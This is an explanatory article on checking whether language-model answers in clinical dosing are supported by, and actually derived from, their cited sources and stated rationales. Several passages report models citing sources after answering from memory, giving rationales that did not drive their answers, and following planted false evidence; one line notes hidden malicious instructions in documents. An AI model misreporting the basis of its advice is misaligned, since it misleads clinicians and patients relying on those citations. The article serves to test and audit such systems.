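| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotations fully support it | Full support, counting the rest of the text supplied | Quotations fully support it, under a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% | 83% |
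| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% | 8% |

Most models can now copy a quotation accurately, but the quotation often covers only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention the twelfth week.

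Extra details like this made up most of the failures. Zhang and colleagues also counted claims as failures if they made a recommendation stronger than the source did, extended it to more patients, or turned an association into a cause. Outright contradictions were very rare.

For most models, the missing detail was usually in the text they had received. When a judge searched the supplied sections for it, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. Software confirmed that the extra passages were genuine, but only one model judged whether they filled the gap. The original 37% still matters to doctors, who would have to open the guideline to check the other claims.

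Some of the scores were low because the instructions asked for a short passage. When the team asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the quotations grew by about a quarter and most models improved. The hospital could make the same change to its prompt at almost no cost. Long sentences also lowered the scores, but they don't explain the whole difference between models. Even among claims under 25 words, quotations fully supported 81% of those from GPT-5.4 and 59% of those from Claude Opus 5.

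The fourth column is the closest to SourceCheckup's measure, because in both the judge could read more than a short quotation. The figures of 85% to 93% are much higher than GPT-4o's 70%, but the test was easier because a program had written the questions from the guidelines and the prompt nearly always included the right section. Scores would probably be lower for a patient whose problem no guideline covers.

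*Evidotes (2026)* describes a tool that brings research evidence to people reading other patients' health posts, and it reports a similar gap. Of 621 quotations, 601 matched their sources word for word or closely. A doctor then reviewed 50 claims with such quotations and found that the individual sources directly supported 43. Five of the other seven combined information from several sources. Combining sources can be legitimate (the apixaban dose combines a label with a chart), but the reader has to check the combination as well as each source.

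### How far to trust an automatic judge

All these studies depend on software to judge support for thousands of claims, and a judge that is usually right can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a checker catches 88% of unsupported statements (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 88% of supported ones (its specificity). It examines 1,000 statements, of which 10% are unsupported:

| | Flagged | Passed |
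|---|---|---|
| 100 unsupported statements | 88 | 12 |
| 900 supported statements | 108 | 792 |

Only 88 of the 196 flags (45%) are correct. This share falls as the monitored system makes fewer unsupported statements. If 30% of the statements were unsupported, 76% of the same checker's flags would be correct.

The checker is still worth having. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that tracing one ambiguous reference by hand takes two to five minutes. At that rate, a reviewer would need 33 to 83 hours to check all 1,000 statements, but 7 to 16 hours to check just the flagged ones. Of the 804 statements that passed, 12 (1.5%) would be unsupported.

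The 88% in this example resembles a figure from the 2024 version of SourceCheckup, in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs. But agreement combines both kinds of error, so that figure gives neither sensitivity nor specificity. The doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average, which limits how precisely anyone can grade GPT-4. The methods section also describes the doctors as scoring whether GPT-4's decision was correct. If they saw the decision first, it may have swayed them.

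The share of flags that prove correct varies widely between studies. Wu and colleagues report that doctors confirmed 105 of 110 GPT-4 verdicts that a statement had no support. Jin and colleagues ran their small judge over about 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, which people had presumably chosen with some care. It flagged about 5% as contradicting their sources, and two reviewers confirmed 32 of the 100 flags they examined. Some of the others arose because the judge had only the abstract, or because the software had extracted a garbled claim.

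When Zhang and colleagues' judge erred, it tended to be too strict. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts, and both agreed with all 30 that it had rated fully supported. Of the 40 it had marked down, one researcher would have passed four and the other six. In medicine, errors of strictness are preferable to errors of leniency, though the sample is small. Grok 4.3 was a stricter judge still, and using it lowered GPT-5.4's score among claims with genuine quotations from 77% to 64%, so scores from different judges are hard to compare.

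### When judges miss bad citations

Model judges fail most clearly when they don't have the source. Without it, the three models that scored answers for Ahmed and colleagues mostly gave high scores to text that looked well referenced, and their verifiability ratings agreed no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the models had a report on the PubMed records, alpha rose to 0.89.

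That high agreement may only mean that the report largely determined the score, so the model judges still need to be checked against clinicians. Their verifiability ratings correlated well with those of two senior neurologists (0.73). In a larger comparison with one of those neurologists and the trainee, the correlation was only 0.25, slightly lower than without the report.

A model judging whether a source supports a statement can make mistakes even when it has the source. Jin and colleagues tested several models on 14,274 pairs of a claim and an article from five collections. The models had to classify each article as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not giving enough information. The large models, including GPT-5, averaged 72% to 74% correct, and the team's own model, which is small enough to run cheaply, did about as well.

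Those scores probably understate the judges' ability. Two reviewers examined 200 of the small model's supposed errors and found that in about 70% of them, the verdict was defensible or the claim was badly written. In most of the genuine errors, the judge's explanation described the evidence correctly but its verdict contradicted that evidence. A reviewer should therefore read the explanation as well as the verdict.

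A hospital can test its own judge with fairly little effort. It could take 200 correct citations from its apixaban answers and put errors into half of them, for example by changing "two criteria" to "one" or swapping in the passage on hip replacement. The share of altered citations that the judge flags is its sensitivity to those errors, and the share of unaltered ones that it accepts is its specificity. Errors made by hand may be easier to spot than real ones, so clinicians should also review a random sample of citations that the judge has accepted.

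### Checking statements against the patient's record

VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built, checks text about a patient against the notes in that patient's record. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the text into statements, and the notes into facts.
2. For each statement, a search finds the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version.
3. The language model reads the statement with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.
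4. It writes a reason for each label.

One model-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. VeriFact marked this reason as unsupported because the nursing notes recorded that the tube was for a procedure. The patient did have both the tube and septic shock, so a check for those words alone would have passed the sentence.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. On model-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single-fact claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

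Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task. The overall figures support that for sentences, but they depend mostly on the easy cases. Most statements in those summaries had support, so a checker could score well while missing many of the unsupported ones. Doctors also disagree on the statements that most need a reliable verdict. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement among the three fell to between 31% and 34%. This is about the level expected when two clinicians agree and one dissents, since only one of the three possible pairs matches.

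VeriFact did worse on summaries that doctors had written, where its agreement with clinicians was about 79% even with the two negative labels merged into one. One reason is that the doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. A doctor who edits the model's draft after talking to the patient could therefore set off warnings about true statements.

The system also treats the record as correct. If someone has copied an old weight of 64 kg forward in the 84-year-old's notes, VeriFact could find support for either that weight or the current one, and they lead to different doses. The dosing software should take the latest measurement from its dated field rather than from the notes.

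### Full support and bad advice

An answer can pass every test of support and still mislead by omission. Suppose the doctor asks whether a patient who keeps falling should take apixaban at all. The model replies with three accurate statements about stroke prevention, each citing a good trial, and does not mention bleeding. Statement-level support, precision and recall are all 100%, because none of these measures accounts for missing statements. VeriFact does not check for omissions either.

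Measures of support can reward a model for making fewer and safer claims, because it then has fewer chances to fail. Wu and colleagues point out that quoting known sources word for word would get a perfect score. A second score, for completeness, addresses this problem. Before the test, clinicians list what a good answer to each question must include, such as the bleeding risk and the patient's wishes. A person then has to read the answers, because a program can miss points that are worded differently. When Ahmed and colleagues used a program to look for expected points, they found that 70% of the points it had marked as missing were in the text in other words.

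Selective citing is harder to detect when the reader has never heard of the omitted study. A separate search for evidence against the recommendation can help, as long as it doesn't start from the articles the model cited.

Poor sources can also lead to bad advice. A blog can support a statement as fully as a large trial can, and the judges described here mostly don't assess study quality. Several sources that agree may all rest on the same weak data. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence launched a feature in July that scores the certainty of the literature it cites. Such a score could warn a doctor about a weak study, but it would not reveal a stronger study that the answer left out.

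Even a respected source can misreport the evidence it cites. One of the 32 errors that Jin and colleagues confirmed was a guideline's statement that leg exercises before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The cited trial had found no lasting benefit in that period. If a model cited the guideline for this statement, the citation would pass a support check, and the doctor would discover the error only by following the guideline's citation to the trial.

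## Testing whether the cited source shaped the answer

A citation can pass every support check even if the model answered from memory and added the source afterwards. To find out whether the label's dosing section shaped the apixaban recommendation, someone has to change the model's input and see whether the output changes.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation in December 2024:

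1. The cited document is one that the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

Software can check the first condition against a list, and a support check covers the second. The text alone cannot show whether the third is met, that the source shaped the answer, because a model that remembered the answer can write the same sentence and citation as one that read it in the document.

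A support check can detect some cases of post-rationalisation. In the example about the capital of Germany, a second document mentions only Berlin's nightlife. A model that searched for any passage containing "Berlin" might cite that document for the claim about the capital, and the check would catch the error. But if the model cited a document that does name the capital, the check would not detect the post-rationalisation.

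Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the answer or the way the model reaches it. Adding an irrelevant document should leave the citation unchanged if the answer stays the same. Their experiment used the second test.

### Moving a citation by copying a phrase

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. It answered real users' questions from five short Wikipedia passages. The team took a phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long (such as "Emperor penguin"), and added it to the end of a different document. Then they asked the question again. A bare phrase adds no evidence, so the citation should have stayed put. Instead, the model cited the altered document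 for the phrase in:

- 12% of cases when the document was random
- 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it
- 55% when the model had cited it for something else

So the position of a few words can determine which passage a model cites. This is a concern for a dosing tool because the label's passage on hip replacement contains "2.5 mg twice daily" without anyone planting it.

The team planted the phrase to attract a citation, so the figure in the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, measures how often the phrase succeeded, not the rate in ordinary answers. The percentages also leave out the roughly one-third of cases in which the old phrase did not reappear in the new answer. Counting all 1,344 random documents would reduce the 12% to about 9%. A citation that moves is also weak evidence of where the answer came from, because the model could have taken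 "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

The experiment also lacked a comparison run with no planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

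When words were planted in relevant but uncited passages, 9% to 15% of citations went to those passages on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3% did on a set based on web pages. Without the planted words, the model cited none of these passages for the same claims, so the planting accounts for the whole effect.

The comparison mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for something else. On one set of questions, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in the answer in 58 of 69 cases, but it had cited the same passage in all 69 before the alteration. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the figure fell to 9 of 69. Wallat and colleagues describe counting in this stricter way, so their 55% is probably much less inflated by citations that were already there.

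Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that their results may have an innocent explanation. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions. Nobody has checked the cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

They ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising, since the agents' training did not penalize wrong citations.

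### Watching the model decide to cite

Researchers with access to a model's internals can study citation more directly. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They asked each question twice, once with a sentence containing the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

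They then copied activations (the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text) from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. For each copy, they measured how strongly the model favoured opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of that preference in one run. A score of 1 meant that copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one fully restored the citation, and 0 meant that it had no effect.

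The citation depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. An early layer of the model marked "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carried the mark over to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activation at that one word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among those that affected the citation most.

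This suggests that the model may produce the answer and the citation through separate processes. A model that cited by matching names would do badly with the apixaban label, where nearly every paragraph mentions the drug.

The evidence covers one small model, single-fact questions and mostly one-sentence documents. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that the two routes are separate. The design may also have favoured name matching, because the irrelevant sentences were usually about something else and a shared name was therefore a reliable sign of relevance. A sentence about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test.

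The team found some sign that the mechanism extends to questions with several documents. Strengthening the same parts of the model by 20% on these questions raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%, but almost all answers still had citation errors.

### Removing passages

A hospital can't inspect the activations of a commercial model, but it can control what goes into the prompt. The simplest approach is to take something out. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a systematic version called context attribution, which looks for the parts of the prompt that led the model to make a statement. It works as follows:

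1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences and compute the probability that the model would still make the same statement.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, at least 32 times in their tests.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that remain.

The formula has one weight per sentence:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

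Here p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, and each v is 1 if the sentence is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. A large weight w means the sentence made the statement much more likely. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

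The method can find a sentence that influenced the answer without supporting it, which often means the model misread the sentence. It also identified malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential sentence over 95% of the time. If no sentence gets a high score, the model may have answered from memory.

The method needs the probabilities of the model's tokens, which many commercial systems don't provide. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, instead remove one document at a time, generate a new answer and compare the wording and citations with the original. Their software then sorts the documents:

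| | Removing it changed the output | Removing it changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Cited without clear influence |
| Not cited | Influential but uncited | Low influence |

The right-hand column is less certain than the left. Removing the label might lower the model's probability of writing "2.5" from 95% to 60%, but "2.5" would still be the most likely dose, so the output would look the same. Faizan and Alharthi prove a version of this for cases where the model is nearly certain of each token. In those cases, a visible change in the output reflects a real shift in the model's probabilities, but an unchanged output doesn't rule out a shift. The left-hand column also has a weakness, because the cutoff for "influential" is normally the median score for that answer, so about half the documents pass by design.

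Removing a source is a poor test when the same information is available elsewhere. If the prompt contains both the label and a guideline that repeats the apixaban rule, removing either one may not change the answer. If the hospital removes both, the model may still reproduce the rule from its training data. It would then recommend 2.5 mg with and without the documents, even if it had relied on them the first time.

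### Changing the weight limit

Altering a passage avoids this problem because the passage and the model's memory then support different answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six open models this way. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

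Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory, depending on the model. In one case, the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model wrote that it began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages. Within one family of models, the share of claims from memory mostly rose with model size. The largest had only 14 billion weights, so the trend may not continue in the much bigger models that hospitals are likely to use.

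Abbas and colleagues tried ContextCite on only one model, where it did no better than guessing at separating the two kinds of claim. Four automatic support checkers also performed at about chance. The paper attributes this to models answering from memory and then picking citations that agree with their answers. That would explain why support checks fail on unaltered sources, but in this experiment the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, and the checkers still missed it. Checkers that miss a changed year might also miss a changed dose.

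For apixaban, the hospital could change "60 kg or less" in the label's dosing passage to "50 kg or less". Under the altered rule, the 84-year-old, at 57 kg, meets only the age criterion and should get 5 mg. Adding the 75 kg patient of the same age makes it possible to tell three explanations apart:

| How the model arrives at the dose | 57 kg patient, limit 60 kg | 57 kg patient, limit 50 kg | 75 kg patient, limit 60 kg |
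|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule in the passage | 2.5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| Applies the rule from memory | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |
| Halves the dose for old patients | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |

The first column is all that a doctor would normally see.

The test takes little effort, but it is easy to get wrong. The hospital has to change the limit everywhere in the prompt, including any guideline or trial summary that repeats it. Abbas and colleagues at first altered the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title. Fixing this roughly halved their estimates. The hospital should also run each version several times, since the dose may vary by chance, and keep the altered label out of the live system.

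The size of the change also matters. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years off, but 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. A model may reject a number as implausible even though it used the passage. A limit of 55 kg would give the same expected doses as 50 kg and look more natural.

A model might also stick to 2.5 mg because following the altered rule means withdrawing a precaution. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on pairs of cases that differed in one fact about the patient. On average, the models correctly applied a medication warning in 57.7% of cases but correctly dropped it in only 37.1%. Those tests changed the patient rather than the source, but the same bias toward keeping precautions could affect the apixaban test. The hospital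 can check by raising the weight limit to 80 kg, which makes the 75 kg patient eligible for 2.5 mg. If the model switches from 5 mg to 2.5 mg for this patient but never changes its answer for the other patient, the bias is a likely cause.

If the dose changes with the limit, that is good evidence that the passage influenced it. An unchanged dose is harder to interpret, because the model might have used the passage and then rejected the altered number. The test shows whether the model follows the passage or its memory when the two differ, but it cannot fully settle which one determined the answer with the original label, where they agreed and either could have been enough.

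The model's answer may also mention the conflict. When the altered passages dated a television show's last season to 2029, the largest Qwen model answered 2029 but added that the dates seemed too high and could be an error. It added such a warning in about a quarter of cases, and the smaller models almost never did. The hospital should count these answers separately, because they are probably the kind it wants.

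### A safer model can be a less faithful one

If someone lowers the weight limit in the cited label to 50 kg and the model still recommends 2.5 mg, the model fails a test of faithfulness, but its answer protects the patient from the corrupted label.

Ahmed and colleagues treated this kind of resistance as a strength. They planted 15 false statements in the evidence from their knowledge graph, five for each pair of diseases, and had GPT-4.1 answer from it. Some statements swapped the antibodies of two diseases, some reversed the ages at which patients lose the ability to walk, and some named the wrong first treatment. The model answered correctly despite the false evidence in 12 cases (80%), mixed true and false information in one, and followed the false evidence in two.

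Both failures were in treatment advice. In one, the model repeated that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard treatment. In the other, it recommended corticosteroids as the first treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and dismissed the treatment that works. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models defer to retrieved evidence on treatment. Two cases are weak evidence for that, but the possibility is worrying for a dosing tool.

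With only 15 cases, the true rate of resistance could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. It is also unclear what the model relied on when it resisted. The methods section describes injecting false statements but not deleting the true ones that contradicted them. If the true statements remained in the prompt, the model could have followed them without relying on memory. The prompts also told the model to add its clinical expertise, which gave it a reason to overrule the evidence.

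The paper reports that all 15 errors were detectable because each could be traced to its source. No clinicians looked for the errors in the experiment, so it did not test whether doctors would find them. When the model corrected a false fact from memory, that part of the answer did not come from the sources it listed.

Other experiments found much less resistance. *ClashEval* (Wu, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions, some of them about drug doses. The models replaced their own correct answers with wrong retrieved content over 60% of the time, though less often when the content was unrealistic or when they had been confident in their answers. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested nine leading models on medical evidence with false and sometimes nonsensical treatments inserted, and the models neither questioned the evidence nor refused to answer.

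The difference may arise because a single false fact among many true ones is easier to reject than a prompt in which all the evidence is false. The hospital therefore can't assume that its model will resist a corrupted label just because GPT-4.1 resisted most of 15 planted errors.

A model that resists the altered label may also be undesirable. If the FDA really did lower the weight limit to 50 kg, the new label would look exactly like the altered one in the test. A model that kept to the old limit would then recommend half the proper dose for patients who weigh between 50 and 60 kg and meet no criterion except age. The model has little information to distinguish bad documents from good updates, so resistance blocks both.

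A sensible solution is to protect the documents by other means. Software can compare each stored label with the official version every night and raise an alarm if a single character differs. The hospital can then choose a model that follows its passages closely, and instruct it to give no dose when a passage conflicts with what it would otherwise have said. Not every model will follow that instruction reliably, but the hospital can conveniently test this with the altered label.

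### Is support enough?

A doctor arguably needn't care whether the cited source shaped the answer, because anyone who opens the label can confirm the 84-year-old's dose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call sources that support a statement "corroborative" and sources that caused it "contributive". Corroboration is what matters for choosing this patient's dose. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they say that a passage that didn't produce the claim can't confirm it. The label's authority comes from the FDA and the trial behind it, whether or not the model used the text.

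The argument holds only if the doctor opens the source and the source settles the question. For the patient who keeps falling, a model could recommend apixaban by default and then cite only trials that agree. The doctor could not tell that contrary evidence would never have changed the recommendation. The hospital can test for this by adding a strong study with the opposite result to the prompt and checking whether the advice changes, or at least becomes more cautious.

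Faithfulness also matters more to a hospital than to an individual doctor, because the hospital relies on the model's answers to reflect updates to its documents. A model that answers from its training will appear to follow a drug label until the label changes. It may then cite the new label while giving the old dose. A doctor who opens the link will catch the error, but one who has found the previous hundred citations correct may have stopped opening the links.

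The hospital also can't rely on software to flag such answers as they appear. The best signal Abbas and colleagues found, a comparison of the model's probabilities with and without the passages, mostly detects whether the model could have answered from memory, not whether it did. At the strictest settings they tried, fewer than half of the flagged claims had come from memory. For now, the hospital has to run the altered-label test in advance and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model.

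## Writing a structured rationale and testing whether it is true to the model

The altered-label test shows whether the apixaban dose depends on the cited passage. The doctor also reads a rationale, and the reasons in it can all be true of the patient even if none of them affected the answer. The form in which the model writes its reasons partly determines how easily the hospital can check whether they did.

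### A rationale in fixed fields

The hospital could make the model fill in the same fields for every dose:

| Field | Entry for the 84-year-old |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily |
| Patient facts | Nonvalvular atrial fibrillation; age 84; weight 57 kg (12 days ago); creatinine 1.2 mg/dL (yesterday) |
| Rule and version | US label, section 2.1, April 2025: 2.5 mg if the patient meets at least two of three criteria |
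| How each fact meets the rule | Age 80 or over: met. Weight 60 kg or less: met. Creatinine 1.5 or more: not met |
| Certainty | The label settles the dose if these facts are right; it does not settle whether the patient should take an anticoagulant |
| Missing data | No current medication list |
| Alternatives | 5 mg twice daily, which the label gives for patients who meet fewer than two criteria; other anticoagulants not compared |
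| What would change the advice | Weight above 60 kg: 5 mg. Ketoconazole or ritonavir: avoid the combination. Prosthetic heart valve: apixaban not recommended |

Medical schools already grade written reasoning under similar headings. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes one such tool, IDEA, which scores a trainee's notes on a summary of the case, the possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives. Graders using IDEA agreed only moderately (reliability scores of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect), and a revised version reached 0.84. Both versions measure how well the reasoning is written, so full marks for the table above would not show whether the model used the reasoning in it.

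The last row is the most useful for testing, because each entry predicts what the model will do. If the rationale is true to the model, changing the weight in the prompt to 61 kg should change the dose to 5 mg, and raising the creatinine to 1.7 should not affect the dose.

A free chain of thought yields fewer predictions of this kind. It might cover the patient's age at length and omit weight, and software would have trouble detecting the gap, whereas an empty row in a table is obvious. But a model that halves the dose for everyone over 80 will still fill in the creatinine row if the table has one, so a complete table is no evidence that the model applied the rule.

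Free reasoning may also reduce accuracy. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, 82 of the models did worse. Weak models lost the most, but GPT-4o also dropped by 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.6. The loss was larger when the reasoning was longer, even relative to direct answers to the same items. Many of the tasks were extraction or classification, which probably need little reasoning, so the result may not carry over to a hard treatment decision. It does suggest keeping the rationale short for a simple dose.

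### Letting code apply the rule

As in UpDoc, the product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, the hospital can leave the decision to ordinary code and use the language model only to read the chart. For apixaban, the code needs two lines:

criteria met = (age ≥ 80) + (weight ≤ 60) + (creatinine ≥ 1.5)

dose = 2.5 mg if criteria met ≥ 2, otherwise 5 mg

Each comparison counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The sum of these values determines the dose, so a rationale that includes the sum is faithful by construction.

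*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of labour with a system called MedDEx. A language model extracts the patient's facts as fixed values, code follows the guideline's decision tree, and the model then writes up the result. On one set of guideline cases, MedDEx reached the right conclusion 96% of the time with one small model and 92% with another. The best method in which the model applied the guideline itself reached 84% and 75%, respectively.

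The gain shrank to under half a point on a second set of cases, because the guideline often allowed several options and the language model still had to choose one. The same would happen with the patient who keeps falling, because no rule determines that choice.

Even where a rule exists, several things remain unverified:

- **The facts.** In a test on lung cancer records, MedDEx used code to calculate the stage of the cancer from findings that the model had extracted. The stage was exactly right in at most 32% of cases. That was still better than the other methods, and the models were small, but a correct formula can't repair a wrong input. Larger models also misread charts. *PhysicianBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a type of stomach-acid drug when the chart listed one, pantoprazole. If a model missed ketoconazole in the same way, the apixaban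 code would have no reason to raise a warning.
- **The choice of rule.** The code above gives a dose for anyone with an age, a weight and a creatinine result, including a patient with a prosthetic heart valve or one who needs apixaban after a hip replacement. Something has to check that the rule applies before the code runs.
- **The translation into code.** Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft the rules, then checked them with example cases and by hand. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a language model turns each recommendation into a decision tree and another model call checks that every branch leads to an output, before software compiles the tree into a short program. A model that checks another model's reading of a guideline may share its mistakes. For apixaban, a pharmacist can test every combination of the three criteria in a few minutes.
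- **The final wording.** If a language model writes up the result, it can still get the dose wrong, so the software should print the dose itself.

These checks matter more for larger guidelines. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes both the rules, based on British national guidelines, and the facts about the patient. A logic program combines the two, and an investigator can trace every recommendation back to individual rules. This documents the calculation very well, but the investigator would still have to compare the rules with the guideline and the facts with the chart.

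### Removing the stated reasons

Where no code determines the answer, the hospital has to test the written reasons against the model's behaviour. The most common method is the ablation test, in which the hospital removes a stated reason from the input and asks the model again.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the reasons they gave. It used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to list up to five reasons before answering, each with an exact quotation from the question, so the researchers knew which text to remove. They blanked out one quotation at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

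Removing steps lowered average accuracy for all three models, by one to five points. The paper also reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which is true of the rates it compares, but those rates cover different questions. The "rescue" rate covers only the questions that a model first got wrong, and ChatGPT got just eight wrong. The published figures imply that ChatGPT lost about five correct answers per 100 through the removals and gained about three.

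*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models, most of them open, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts overall, 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. The paper calls this difference a "correctness paradox" and attributes it to models often reaching correct answers by shortcuts and then adding plausible medical language.

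If so, the most accurate models could have the least trustworthy rationales. But both studies assume that removing a reason that mattered will change the answer, and the apixaban rule shows that this assumption can fail.

### When any two reasons are enough

The 84-year-old meets exactly two criteria, age and weight. If the model follows the rule, removing either one eliminates the basis for 2.5 mg, and a faithful rationale that names both scores 2 out of 2.

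Suppose that the creatinine is 1.7. The patient then meets all three criteria, and a faithful rationale lists them all. Removing any one of them still leaves two, so the dose stays at 2.5 mg. The rationale scores 0 out of 3, although it describes exactly how the model chose the dose.

Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that more causes are present than it needs. The table shows what happens if the hospital changes the facts instead of deleting them, which avoids the complication that a careful model may ask for missing data:

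| Age | Weight | Creatinine | Model that applies the rule | Model that halves the dose for old patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 57 kg | 1.7 | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 70 | 57 kg | 1.7 | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |
| 84 | 75 kg | 1.7 | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 84 | 57 kg | 1.2 | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 84 | 75 kg | 1.2 | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 70 | 57 kg | 1.2 | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| 70 | 75 kg | 1.7 | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| 70 | 75 kg | 1.2 | 5 mg | 5 mg |

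The second, third and fourth rows each change one fact from the first row. The model that applies the rule never changes its dose, so it scores 0 out of 3. The model that looks only at age changes its dose once. If it wrote the same rationale, listing all three criteria, it would score 1 out of 3, and the test would rank its false rationale above the true one.

Changing the facts two at a time fixes this, because one of the pairs produces the 75 kg patient, for whom the rule and the habit give different answers. The two models differ in only two of the eight versions, so a tester who picked a few at random could easily miss the difference. Running all eight versions takes little work, but ten facts would produce 1,024, and the tester would have to choose which to run.

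The same problem affects research on the inside of models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a simple program with two internal parts that each copy the input. The program outputs 1 if either part is 1. The usual test is to disable one part, but that doesn't change the output, so the test can't identify which part produced it. The paper recommends reporting that either part is enough. Similarly, a rationale can state that any two of the three criteria would justify the dose.

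A complementary test keeps the stated reasons and removes everything else. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard measure, called sufficiency:

loss = P(answer | whole case) − P(answer | stated reasons only)

A small loss means the stated reasons were enough to produce the answer. The patient with three criteria would pass this test, which corrects the score of 0 out of 3. But the model that uses only age would also pass, because age is among the reasons kept in the input, so the hospital needs both kinds of test.

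### Why correct answers score lower

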